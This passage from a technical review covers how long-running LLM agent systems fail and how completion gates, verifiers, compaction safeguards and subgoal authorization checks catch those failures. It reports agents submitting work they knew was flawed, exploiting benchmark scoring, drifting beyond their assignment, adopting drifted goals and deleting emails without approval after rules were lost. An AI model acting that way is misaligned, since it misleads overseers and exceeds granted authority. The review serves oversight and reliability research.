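Agents that noticed the mistake were almost no more likely to recover than those that didn't. In software repairs, agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they had noticed it. In terminal tasks, they recovered in 18% of runs if they had noticed it and 16% if they hadn't. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of task to feedback, because a failing software test exposes an error that the agent has overlooked. That is plausible, but they did not run the same tasks with and without tests, so recovery may just have been harder in the terminal tasks.

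These figures also exclude the 43% of failed runs in which the annotators found no single mistake that started the failure.

### Errors that follow errors

In the same data, a mistake was much more likely after another mistake. In terminal tasks, a step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. In software repairs, the figures were 3.0% and 40.4%.

In the terminal tasks, 45% of runs contained at least one wrong step, and those runs averaged 7.5 wrong steps each. Across all runs, about 10.9% of steps were wrong, and the average run had 31 steps. If mistakes occurred independently at that rate, about 97% of runs of that length would contain at least one. The propagation formula, applied to steps like these, would therefore predict too many affected runs and too few errors in each affected run.

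Some errors directly cause later ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that builds a database table and mistakenly includes deleted records. Every later analysis uses that table, so all the totals are too high. In another example, a command fails without a visible error, and the agent issues further commands that depend on it.

Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 agent runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened the tasks in stages by adding subtasks. Success declined slowly at first and then fell sharply. If the error rate per step were constant, the largest losses would come at the start, because each extra step would remove the same fraction of the remaining successes. The error rate may therefore rise as tasks grow, for example because agents lose track of earlier instructions.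 The tested models, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, are old by now, and current models may not show the sharp drop until tasks are longer.

Errors are also hard for a supervisor to spot from the last step of a run. In about 84% of the failed terminal and software runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, that step looked correct on its own.

### Faults injected on purpose

Several things may go wrong at once in an ordinary run, which makes it hard to tell which faults an agent can handle. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces one fault at a time. Its five faults come from MAST, a list of 14 ways groups of agents fail. According to *OrchestraBench*, Cemri and colleagues compiled that list in 2025 from more than 1,600 records of runs in seven agent frameworks.

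The test task is a chain of calculations in which each stage uses the previous result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the chain 30 times with each fault. The researchers then described the same calculations as a loan application that passes from an intake officer to a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager.

| Injected fault | Correct final result, plain arithmetic | Correct final result, loan application |
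|---|---|---|
| A tool call fails | 100% | 70% |
| The instruction for a stage is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| False information enters the context (context pollution) | 0% | 0% |
| Subagents' results conflict | 0% | 0% |
| A stage acts too early (premature action) | 0% | 0% |

When the tool failed, the model did the calculation itself. When the instruction was ambiguous, it sometimes guessed the right operation. The other three faults went uncorrected, and the wrong value reached every later stage. In chains of three to seven stages, each extra stage added one more wrong result.

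Retries did not help with those three faults because the fault was still present at each new attempt. The model repeated the error, and the researchers detected it later. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 produced much the same pattern, although Opus 4.8 recovered from conflicting results in 10% of its runs.

The zeros are weak evidence of how often real systems fail. A single model played every stage, and each stage saw only what the previous one passed on, so a wrong number was almost certain to reach the end. The invoice run is less fragile because the matching agent can consult the purchase order. The perfect score for tool faults is also partly due to the task, since a model can add numbers when its calculator fails but can't transfer money when its banking tool fails.

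The result about retries probably generalizes better, because it doesn't depend on arithmetic. Retrying a step helps if the cause of the failure was temporary, such as a brief outage at the warehouse. But if the delivery agent returned an incomplete list of 340 invoices and the coordinator treated it as complete, asking the coordinator to rewrite its report will repeat the mistake.

### Documents that pass through many edits

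Agents often hand over a document, such as a ledger, along with the report. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much of a document survives repeated editing. Its test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of document, from recipes to code.

One of them is the accounting ledger of a non-profit organisation:

1. A model receives the ledger and splits it into separate files, one for each category of expense.
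2. In a new session, the model receives those files and merges them back into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the result with the original. If both edits were perfect, the two have the same content.
4. The next pair of edits starts from the result, including any errors in it.

This design lets the researchers measure errors without writing a correct answer for every edit. The program compares meaning instead of exact wording. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g does.

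After 20 edits, the average score was 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.5% for GPT-5.4, an average loss of about 25% across the three. Across all 19 models, the loss was about 50%. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to notice.

Most of the loss came from occasional large errors, although the averages make the decline look gradual. For the three strongest models, more than 80% of the loss came from pairs of edits that lowered the score by at least ten points. After two edits, 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 14% of GPT-5.4's contained such an error. After 20 edits, the shares were 38% and 55%, so a short trial would usually miss the problem.

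Short trials can also rank models wrongly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20 edits, GPT-5 had fallen to 48% and Kimi K2.5 to 64%.

The damage grew with the size of the document. GPT-5.4 finished with a score of 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 60% on documents of about 10,000. Unrelated files in the context lowered scores by two to eight points after 20 edits in the four models tested.

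In tests by Laban and colleagues, four GPT models scored about six points lower on average with tools to read files, write files and run code than without them. The models often rewrote whole files instead of making small changes with code. The researchers used a simple harness and note that a better one might help more. Python code was the main exception to the study's overall result, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly.

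A company would seldom split and merge the same ledger ten times, so the 25% isn't a forecast for ordinary work. The test also had no step for checking the result against the original. Models are improving quickly. GPT-4o, the second-weakest model in the test, finished at 14.7%, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, finished at 71.5%.

Even so, the experiment is a clear case of false success propagation. Each session returned a document that the next session treated as correct. Since the original was no longer available, later sessions could not detect that an amount had changed.

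### Work that does not converge

An agent may also stay on one step and never hand anything over, which a heartbeat doesn't reveal. An early example comes from Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Andon Labs in which models ran a simulated vending machine business. In some runs, the model misunderstood a delivery date or forgot an order, then became stuck on an irrelevant problem and rarely returned to the business.

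*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a newer test by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 computer tasks that require agents to work across email, banking sites, office programs and other software. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, completing 20.6% of the tasks.

The researchers divided the runs of five models into windows of five steps and classified what the agent was doing in each. Simple loops were rare, and repetition without progress almost never took up more than 2% of a model's activity. Recovering from errors and repairing them took up less than 7% in every model. Most of these runs failed, which suggests that the figure was not low because there was little to repair. Agents sometimes noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

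More often, agents kept taking different actions without reaching the goal. MiniMax M3 averaged 327 steps per task and completed 4.6% of tasks, while GPT-5.5 averaged 95 steps and completed 13%. In an expense claim, Claude Opus 4.7 carried most of the evidence through a long series of forms but submitted the claim with some incorrect allowances and attachments. A detector that looks for repeated actions would miss such failures because the actions differ.

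Giving an agent more steps doesn't necessarily help, because it may declare itself finished before reaching the limit. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of tasks whether its limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. It used only 95 steps on average, so it must usually have stopped well before the highest limit.

Agents can also lose time by checking their work too much or by sitting idle. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi notes that the model's system card lists "unproductive self-verification" as a weakness. He also mentions a 24-hour study in which the model wasted eight hours idling, and argues that a competent user would have intervened. When an agent works unattended, someone would have to notice the idling before they could intervene.

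### What the receiving step can check

A receiving step can catch an error only if it has something to compare the result with. In one version of their chain, Chen and colleagues gave the model the correct value from the previous stage and allowed it to fix anything that looked wrong. It recovered from 67% of the faults other than tool failures. When they still allowed fixes but withheld the correct value, recovery fell to 8%, about the same as without any special checking. The comparison rests on only 24 pairs of runs, but the difference is too large to be chance.

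In the invoice run, the coordinator should therefore give the payment agent access to the purchase orders and the warehouse's delivery records, not only a report about them. Asking the payment agent to "check carefully" would help little if it had only the report.

Some checks need only a simple program. If the matching agent splits a ledger of 400 entries by supplier, the parts should contain 400 entries in total and add up to the same amount as the original. The program can detect a missing entry from the count, and usually a changed amount from the total. To detect an invoice assigned to the wrong supplier, it has to compare each entry with the original ledger, so the harness should keep a copy that the agents can't change.

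A language model is a less reliable substitute for such a program. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge how much two versions of a document differed. Its scores, like those from the other general methods they tried, accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in the scores from their specialised programs.

Models also differ greatly in how well they detect failure from a transcript. Rahman and colleagues gave six models 600 software runs, about half of which had failed. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed runs and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32%. Using these rates as *d* in the formula, with *f* = 0.1 and ten steps, would give a risk of 17% for GPT-5.5 and 51% for Claude Opus 4.6.

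GPT-5.5 achieved its higher rate partly by flagging many correct runs. The published figures imply that it flagged about 55% of them. If only one step in ten were false, about six in seven alarms would be mistaken, and people might soon ignore them. Finding the cause was even harder, and no model located the first mistake exactly in more than 27% of the failed software runs.

Scout, a far smaller model that Rahman and colleagues trained for this work on labelled runs, did better than the models above. When it chose among several attempts at the same terminal task, 90.2% of the chosen attempts were successful, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. On software repairs, its lead over the best general model was less than a percentage point. This approach needs several complete attempts to choose from, so it suits software repairs but not actions that can't be undone, such as sending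 a payment.

How much a receiving step can check also depends on what the sender includes. Chen and colleagues had a model solve 20 composite calculations, both by dividing the work into steps and by answering in one go. All the intermediate results were available when it worked in steps, but only 37% were when it answered in one go. Every final answer was correct either way, but a later step would have had much less to check in the single answers.

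Evidence is needed most when a coordinator passes on its subagents' results unchecked, as Claude Opus 5 can do. At such a handoff *d* is zero. The payment agent also can't tell from the report which claims the coordinator checked and which it only repeated. A link to the delivery record is more useful than a label marking each result as checked or relayed, because the payment agent can open the link, and the coordinator might get the labels wrong too.

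Checking a sample can be enough to find a large error. Suppose the report lists 400 invoices as delivered and 60 of them have no delivery record. If the payment agent looks up 20 at random in the warehouse system, it has about a 96% chance of finding at least one without a record. If only one of the 400 has no record, the chance falls to 5%, so the agent should still look up each invoice before paying it.

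## Tests of completion checks and crash recovery

A payment agent that is supposed to look up every invoice can skip the lookup. Developers can prevent this with a completion gate, software that decides whether work counts as done and whether the next worker may build on it. A gate can mistakenly accept unfinished work, which produces a false completion, or hold back finished work, which leaves it stranded. For example, the ledger may be correct, but the payment agent never starts.

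### Checking changes before they become permanent

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate called EffectMatch. In the paper's example, a company approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". A database trigger, a rule that runs automatically when certain data changes, also creates a notification that nobody approved. The command returns "success", so an honest agent would report that everything went as planned.

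For a database, EffectMatch works as follows:

1. Before the agent acts, the application lists the exact changes it approves. The approval covers one execution and lapses if the situation changes, for example because somebody blocks the supplier.
2. EffectMatch marks the approval as used and stages the work, which means that it runs the command in a transaction and holds the transaction open. Nothing is permanent yet.
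3. It collects every change in the transaction, including those made by triggers, and compares them with the approved list.
4. If the two match, it commits the transaction, which makes the changes permanent. If a change is missing, extra or different, it discards them all.
5. It writes the outcome to a journal as a terminal record. A later worker may continue only if it finds a record of success there.

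Many outside services can't hold a change open like this. For those services, EffectMatch has to read the result afterwards and block the next step if the result is wrong or unclear. If the change was a wrong payment, it would already have gone out by then.

The researchers tested the gate on 12 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks whose correct changes they had worked out in advance. They introduced faults such as a missing write or an altered amount, which left 117 runs with a wrong result. Without a gate, the system saved all 117. These faults caused no tool errors, so a simpler safeguard that discards the work whenever a tool reports an error also saved all 117. EffectMatch rejected all 117 and saved all 36 correct runs.

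In a larger comparison on 206 tasks, the simpler safeguard, which checks for errors, also withheld 21 of 618 correct results because the agent had hit an error and recovered from it. EffectMatch, which checks the result, withheld none. A check on the result can therefore accept fewer wrong results and withhold fewer correct ones than a check for errors.

But EffectMatch works only when the right answer is available beforehand. For the 206 tasks, the researchers took that answer from an earlier correct run, which ordinary work doesn't have. They had also built the necessary support for only three of the 21 database tasks they examined from a public benchmark. In the invoice run, the company can specify in advance what paying invoice 118 should change, but not which of the 400 invoices will reconcile, because the coordinator's job is to find that out.

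### Killing the process at different points

Zhang and colleagues tested recovery by replaying 18 tasks in six scenarios, five times each, for 540 runs in total. In most scenarios, the process stopped at a chosen point. After each run, two fresh processes each read the saved data and the journal to determine whether the next step could start, for 1,080 checks in total.

| Scenario (90 runs each) | Correct result saved | Terminal record saved | Next step released |
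|---|---|---|---|
| Normal completion | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Process stops after staging | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Process stops after saving the result, before the terminal record | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Process stops after the terminal record | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| First write missing, process stops after staging | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First write missing, process stops after the terminal record | 35 | 90 | 35 |

No fresh process released the next step without a valid result, and no pair of processes released it twice. In 35 runs of the last scenario, the missing write did not affect the result, and EffectMatch correctly let those runs through.

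In the third scenario, every run had saved the correct result, but the process died before writing the terminal record. The fresh processes found no record, so they held all 90 runs even though their work was finished. The same rule prevented false continuation when the process died after staging, before anything had been saved.

A reconciliation program could tell the two apart by comparing the saved data with the approved changes. The test didn't include one, so the 90 finished runs stayed on hold. If the journal and the business data were in the same database, a developer could also save both in one transaction, so that a crash couldn't leave one saved without the other. That isn't possible when the result is a payment at a bank. For runs that crashed after staging, somebody also has to approve the work again, because EffectMatch had already marked their approvals as used.

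These figures don't show how often crashes strand work, because the researchers chose when the process would crash. The runs also replayed fixed tool calls, so the five repetitions of a task are closer to one case than to five.

A completion check can also leave finished work unsaved when nothing has crashed. In 54 runs with live agents, every agent produced the correct result, but EffectMatch at first saved only 51 of the results. The other three tasks succeeded on a rerun, after the researchers changed the software to run any outstanding final check itself when an agent finished.

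Hong (2026), in *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications*, tested a similar gap with a simulated delivery service. Hong killed the worker after the service had carried out a request but before its reply arrived. A new worker recovered the receipt with one query if the service let it look up the request by its original identifier, and otherwise stopped and left the case for a person. Neither case produced a second delivery. AZOWL, a platform for managing agents, and a comparison application built on LangGraph behaved the same way, so the outcome depended on whether the service offered a lookup. Hong ran each condition only once per system.

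### A verifier that cannot change the work

Both of those systems track individual changes. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) instead describes a check at the end of a whole task. To have a task marked complete, a worker submits a claim with evidence. A separate verifier checks eleven conditions, including whether the evidence is sufficient, the task has a clear owner, the information is current and no recovery is still under way. If any condition fails or is unclear, the verifier doesn't accept the claim. A blocked task needs a named owner and a next action before it can be checked again, which should keep it from becoming orphaned.

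The verifier can read the work but can't change it. If it repaired a faulty result and then approved it, nobody would have checked the repair independently.

In the records that Nguyen and Tran released, 1,791 of 1,800 checks with a known outcome ended in success, or 99.5%. This isn't a task success rate, for several reasons:

- A task that the verifier blocks once and later admits adds two checks to the total.
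- Tasks that never reached the verifier don't appear. Of 69 production tasks, only 11 had a recorded check.
- Nobody independently established whether the admitted work was really finished. A verifier that approved everything would score 100%.
- Of all 1,801 recorded checks, including one without an outcome, 97.8% came from a single burst of activity.

Only 17 checks came from production. The verifier admitted nine and blocked eight, a result far from the 99.5% figure. The recorded reason for the blocks is generic, so it's unclear whether all eight tasks were unfinished or the verifier wrongly blocked some finished ones. Nguyen and Tran also report that their monitors found no stalled or abandoned tasks, but the monitors didn't cover every part of the system at all times.

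Nguyen and Tran also tested a second, rule-based checker, whose verdicts had no effect on the work. It flagged 518 claims as risky, but only two of them were blocked cases in the records. They kept the checker advisory. As a gate, it would have held 516 other claims to stop those two. None of the 1,526 claims it rated safe was a recorded false success, but that figure alone could make the checker seem a better gate than it would have been.

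### When to repeat an action and when to stop

A gate also has to deal with agents that want to try again. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ADF-EA*, describe software from Huawei that stands between an agent and the devices it controls. In their main example, a household robot has to pick up an object, open a cabinet, put the object inside and close the cabinet. If the agent asks to repeat an action, the response depends on the evidence about the earlier attempt:

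| Evidence about the earlier attempt | Response |
|---|---|
| Reliable evidence shows that it failed | Allow a retry, if the rules for that action permit one and the agent has retries left |
| It worked, but something has undone its effect and the next step needs it | Allow a repair, such as reopening the cabinet |
| Nobody can tell whether it worked | Look again or stop |
| It worked and the effect still holds | Refuse |

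ADF-EA authorizes completion only if valid evidence covers every required result and no attempt is unresolved. A device's acknowledgement of a command doesn't count as evidence that the command worked. An agent also can't gain extra retries by revising its plan or using another name for the same action.

Li and colleagues also prove that if nothing observable shows whether an action took effect and the service can't recognise a repeat, no gate can guarantee that it will finish every task without false completions or duplicates. In that situation, ADF-EA leaves the task unfinished. The reasoning is the same as in the proof that an agent may pay twice when a payment request is slow.

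The researchers compared ADF-EA with direct calls, which have no gate, and with their own versions of two published methods. ToolGate checks conditions before and after each call. Verified Tool Calls, by Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, checks for an effect before retrying. The test had 17 scripted situations in a simple simulator, with problems such as missing or outdated evidence. The task could be completed in 14 of them.

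| Result | ADF-EA | ToolGate | Verified Tool Calls | Direct calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed with adequate evidence (of 14) | 14 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Accepted as complete although the goal was unmet (of 17) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Improper repeated actions | 0 | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| Stopped unnecessarily (of 14) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

ToolGate never accepted a task as complete when its goal was unmet, but it gave up on five tasks that it could have finished. Direct calls never gave up, but twice accepted a task whose goal was unmet. ADF-EA made neither mistake, though its developers chose the test situations, many of which depend on the distinctions that its rules draw. Each method ran only once per situation, with scripted requests instead of a live model.

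ADF-EA did worse on six new fault-free tasks. It couldn't start one of them because it required an action to produce a fact that was already true. The other three methods, including direct calls, completed all six.

In a household simulator, a live model attempted three tasks under each of two conditions. In the first, the researchers closed a cabinet that the agent had already opened. ADF-EA allowed one repair per task, and all three tasks succeeded. In the second, the robot put the object inside the cabinet, but the evidence of this never arrived. The agent asked four times in total to repeat the action, and ADF-EA refused each time. ADF-EA also did not allow the agent to close the cabinet, so all three tasks ended unfinished, but the agent never claimed success. A person could have checked for the object by looking inside. In a separate scripted run, the evidence arrived on the second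 look, and the robot finished the task without repeating anything.

### What a saved run can restore

After a crash, a gate can help a new worker only with what the old one saved. *StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a long task into phases, such as planning, implementation and review. The system keeps the phases and the checks between them in a file that both the agent and the user can read. When the agent tries to enter the next phase, StateM runs the checks, and if one fails, the agent stays in its current phase.

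StateM saves the current phase, the history of earlier phases, check results and references to evidence files, so a restarted agent can find out where the task stands and which obligations remain. It can't restore unsaved work or the context the model had built up, or reverse actions in outside services. In the invoice run, the saved record might show that the delivery checks are still in progress. But if the agent had kept its last 60 results only in its context, a new agent would have to repeat those checks.

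A crash between phases is harder to handle. StateM carries out the actions for leaving a phase before it records the new one, so a restarted agent may repeat them, for example by emailing suppliers a second time. Qin and colleagues therefore advise developers to make such actions safe to repeat where possible.

Like A2A, StateM distinguishes a paused task from a completed one. It can also prevent an agent from stopping while obligations remain, unless something outside the task is blocking progress. This should reduce premature reports of success, but the agent could keep working indefinitely if a check is impossible to pass. Qin and colleagues therefore recommend limits on retries, time and resources.

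The strength of StateM's gate depends on its checks. A test that the host computer runs is fairly strong evidence, whereas a checklist that the agent fills in is only another self-report. StateM also can't enforce unwritten requirements.

With StateM, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 92.1% of attempts in a benchmark of computer-terminal tasks, compared with a published score of 83.1% for the same model in another harness. The researchers had tuned the instructions and checks to that benchmark, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the gate alone. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 424 of 445 attempts, but nine of those successes were later flagged as possibly exploiting the benchmark's scoring. Qin and colleagues agree that four of the nine should not count, though those four had passed both StateM's checks and the benchmark's own. The researchers report no test of recovery after a crash.

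### The cost of a stricter gate

Suppose that goods have arrived for 380 of the 400 invoices in the March run. The company could require different evidence before the payment agent may pay. The figures below are invented, but they show the choice it faces:

| Evidence required | Paid without delivery (of 20) | Delivered but held (of 380) |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator's report | 20 | 0 |
| A delivery record in the warehouse system | 4 | 19 |
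| A delivery record and a signed delivery note | 0 | 76 |

Requiring the signed note prevents four wrong payments but also delays 57 more invoices that the company should pay. The requirement is worthwhile only if a wrong payment costs more than about 14 delayed ones. That may be true of payments, which are hard to recover, but a similar requirement is probably not worthwhile for a draft report that somebody will read anyway.

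The company can hold fewer payments by applying the gate to each invoice separately. If the gate applies to the whole month, one doubtful delivery holds all 400 payments. EffectMatch takes the narrower approach. In 80 tests with tasks that depended on one another, a failure partway through stopped only the tasks that needed the failed result, and work completed earlier remained valid.

Someone also has to deal with held work. If 76 invoices go to a queue that nobody reads, the gate has replaced false completions with ownerless work. Giving each held invoice an owner and a deadline would help, but none of these studies measured how long held work waited or how often people released it correctly.

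### Comparisons with ungated systems

To establish how much a gate helps, researchers have to run the same tasks without it. Only some of the tests did this:

| Test | Compared with a system without a gate | Included a crash or restart |
|---|---|---|
| EffectMatch, wrong results | Yes | No |
| EffectMatch, lost reply | Yes | Yes |
| EffectMatch, 1,080 checks by fresh processes | No | Yes |
| AZOWL, lost reply | No | Yes |
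| Nguyen and Tran's verifier | No | No |
| ADF-EA, 17 situations | Yes | No |
| ADF-EA, household tasks with a live model | No | No |
| StateM | Only with published scores from another harness | No |

The lost-reply test of EffectMatch comes closest to directly measuring the trade-off between duplicate and unresolved work after a restart. In this test, a remote service had carried out a request, but its reply was missing when the process restarted. Without a gate, the system sent the request again in all 20 runs and caused a duplicate each time. EffectMatch recorded the outcome as uncertain and stopped in all 20 runs, which prevented duplicates but left every run for somebody to resolve.

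None of these tests measures silent reactivation directly, because none closes a task properly and then tries to restart it. The nearest is an EffectMatch test in which Zhang and colleagues presented a used approval a second time. The gate rejected it in all 20 runs. When they switched off the rule that an approval works only once, all 20 runs produced an extra effect. The single-use rule would stop a restored payment agent from reusing an approval from March, but it would not stop a forgotten schedule from opening a new task and obtaining a new approval.

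Hong plans to test requests that a worker sends after its approval is withdrawn, but has not yet run this test. A direct test of silent reactivation would close a task, then deliver a delayed message, wake an old worker, restore a checkpoint and trigger a leftover schedule. Researchers would run it with and without the gate and count the effects that occur after the task closes.

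## Tests of drift in scope and in governing rules

A completion gate compares a result with its assignment. It doesn't help much if the agent has enlarged the assignment, or if the company has changed a rule since approving the work.

Suppose both kinds of drift happen in the March run. On 2 March, the coordinator offers to pay a supplier within ten days in return for a 2% discount, which is scope drift. On 3 March, the finance director lowers the approval limit from 10,000 euros to 2,000. The next day the coordinator clears an invoice for 8,000 euros under its saved plan, which is governance drift. The discount offer stands out in the log because the coordinator has never made one before. The clearance looks like the ones in February, and only the date of the rule change shows that it was wrong.

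Researchers study scope drift by keeping the assignment fixed and observing whether the agent moves away from it. For governance drift, they change a rule during the work and check whether anything stops the actions that relied on the old rule. Experiments on agents' behaviour mostly concern scope drift, while tests of controls cover both.

### Goal drift over long contexts

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) defines goal drift as a tendency to deviate from a neutral baseline, either because the environment offers a competing goal or because the agent has been pursuing another goal to help it achieve its own. The discount offer could have the second cause. The coordinator needs the supplier's cooperation to get an order number, and after a dozen friendly emails it treats good relations with suppliers as part of the job.

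The experiments measured drift over more than 100,000 tokens of context. All the agents tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long time under adversarial pressure, though some kept to their goals much better than others. The researchers found evidence that pattern-matching contributes to drift. As its context grows, an agent tends more to continue the patterns already there.

Newer models are better at resisting direct pressure to drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market, and recent models mostly kept to that goal when the researchers pushed them away from it. But when they were given the context of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted the drift. A company that moves the invoice run to a better model halfway through March, and hands over the old conversation, may therefore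 carry over the discount offers too. Models that were better at putting higher-ranking instructions above lower-ranking ones weren't reliably better at resisting drift, so a company can't rely on that kind of test to choose a model.

Both studies deliberately created the pressure or the drifted context, so they show what can make an agent drift but not how often agents drift in ordinary work. Resistance to drift also has a drawback when rules change. A coordinator that keeps to its January plan under any pressure will go on applying the January approval limit after the limit has changed.

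### Rules lost in a summary

When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the harness can replace it with a summary from which the agent continues, a process called compaction. If the summary omits a rule that is still in force, the agent works without it. Governance drift is the opposite problem, in which the agent still has a rule that is no longer in force.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested this with an inbox-cleaning agent that needs the user's approval before it deletes anything. The researchers compacted the conversation at 100,000 tokens and then told the agent to go on, using five phrasings, such as "continue", with 20 random seeds each, for a total of 100 sessions. *Governance Decay* (2026) measured how often several models broke a policy before and after a single compaction. The researchers then edited the summary by hand for one of the models, GLM.

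| Test | Violations with the rule in context | Violations after the rule went through compaction or was missing | Violations with the rule put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | 0 of 100 sessions | 30 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
| Policy, all models | 0% | 30% | Not tested |
| Policy, GLM with edited summaries | 0% | 60% | 0% |

In 28 of the 30 inbox sessions with unauthorized deletions, the summary had omitted the approval rule. The agent had made no unauthorized deletions in the first 100,000 tokens, so the length of the conversation doesn't explain them. The edited summaries are stronger evidence because they differed only in the policy.

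Putting the rule back worked completely for GLM but only partly in the inbox test. This may be because the inbox test repeated the rule in the user's next message and left the summary unchanged, but the tests also differ in other ways. Results also varied a lot between models. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5 broke the policy in 59% of runs after compaction, and DeepSeek-V4 broke it more often than when it had never received the policy.

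How many rules remain after compaction depends heavily on the test. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), about one rule in three was missing after the first compaction and about two in three after the tenth. A review, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), reports that compaction methods kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints in ConPACT, the larger set of tests that accompanied the inbox experiment.

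Compaction also makes scope drift more likely because of what it drops. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that, in real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than specifications of what to build. In the invoice run, compaction would probably keep "reconcile the March invoices" but might drop "don't discuss payment terms with suppliers". Users often give such instructions only in the conversation, so the agent can't look them up in a file later.

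One remedy is to extract the constraints in a separate step and pin them so that compaction doesn't change them. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, this preserved most of them. Another is to replace old tool outputs with placeholders and leave everything else unchanged. On a benchmark of software repairs, agents using placeholders solved as many tasks as agents using summaries, at a lower cost. The review infers that constraints are lost more because the context is rewritten than because it is shortened. This is plausible, but the number of solved tasks doesn't show how many constraints survived.

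Long-term memory has a similar weakness. When agents condense their memories, they may keep a claim but drop the limits its source placed on its use. For example, a supplier's email asking for early payment could become the memory "pay this supplier early". The review reports such losses in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labeling each memory with how much authority it carries eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

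A pinned or labelled rule can still go out of date. If the harness pins the 10,000-euro limit, that limit will survive every compaction, even after the finance director changes it. The review describes tests in which, once earlier facts had reversed, agents whose memory only grew did worse than agents with no memory. Removing contradicted entries kept the agents accurate.

### A simulated date for the onset of drift

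Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026) simulates 847 workflows rather than observing real agents. In the simulation, drift begins after a median of 73 interactions, with half of all cases between 52 and 114. Drift counts as detectable when a score falls below 0.85. The score falls by 0.08 points per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 points between interactions 300 and 400. By interaction 500, drift affects 53.2% of financial analysis systems and 31.8% of enterprise automation systems. These figures depend on what Rath built into the simulation, and real agents might decline faster, more slowly or not at all.

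*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) mentions that the workflows were simulated, but it cites the 73 interactions as observed data. It uses the figure to support the claim that an agent without adaptive controls will break a safety limit within hundreds of operations of its first detectable problem. The simulation can't support that claim, though it might suggest an experiment that could.

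Their own proposal compares an agent's recent actions with its usual ones and restricts the agent as the difference grows. It also checks for suspicious sequences, such as five transfers of 4,800 dollars to the same account, each of which would be normal alone. They have not tested it empirically. It might flag a coordinator that starts writing to suppliers about discounts. It would be less likely to catch the 8,000-euro clearance, because the coordinator's behaviour hasn't changed.

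### Comparing a new subgoal with the original grant

An agent often can't plan all of its work in advance, so it adds subgoals as it learns more. Each subgoal may need only tools the agent already has. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes software that checks every added subgoal against the task a person approved.

The person first approves a contract in a structured format. It lists the permitted sequences of actions, the resources the agent may use, the conditions that must hold at the end, the states that must never occur, and any outstanding obligations, such as a review. To add, replace or delegate a subgoal, the agent must submit the change in the same format, with every sequence of actions that could follow, and its explanation in ordinary language does not count.

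The main test is whether the change opens up anything new:

*K*<sub>new</sub> ⊆ *K*<sub>parent</sub> ∩ *K*<sub>task</sub>

Here *K*<sub>new</sub> contains the action sequences possible under the proposed change. *K*<sub>parent</sub> contains those still open under the goal that the subgoal serves, and *K*<sub>task</sub> contains those the contract still permits after everything the agent has already done. The checker also requires the following:

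- No sequence may pass through a forbidden state.
- The subgoal may not use more resources than its parent.
- Obligations carry over unless evidence shows that somebody has met them.
- Completing the subgoal must still achieve what the parent goal required.
- The policy and the relevant facts must not have changed since the proposal.

If all of this holds, the checker allows the change. If it finds a violation, it denies the change, and if it can't decide, it blocks the work. If a rule or relevant fact has changed, it suspends the task until a fresh check against the current versions succeeds. Another check runs just before each action with an outside effect.

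Zhu and Wang use a failed software release to illustrate why an agent's history matters. The agent is permitted to select an unreviewed version of the software, record a review, and direct customers' traffic to that version, but it must record the review before directing traffic. A control that only checks whether directing traffic is on a list of permitted actions will allow it even if no review took place.

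They tested the design on 48 matched pairs of cases. The two cases in a pair had the same contract, tools and starting point, but one stayed within the task and the other drifted. All 48 benign cases finished under every control. The controls differed in how they handled the 48 drifted ones:

| Control | Stopped in time | Reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 4 | 33 |
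| Declared purpose of each step | 9 | 33 |
| Check of the final state | 4 | 33, all detected afterwards |
| Check of the whole action sequence | 37 | 0 |
| Full check of subgoals | 48 | 0 |

The full check denied 43 cases and sent five for reauthorization. Those five are the closest to governance drift, because a rule or relevant fact had changed since the earlier approval. The check of the whole sequence let all five through. It also let through five cases in which the agent widened its access to resources and one in which it combined subgoals without the necessary evidence.

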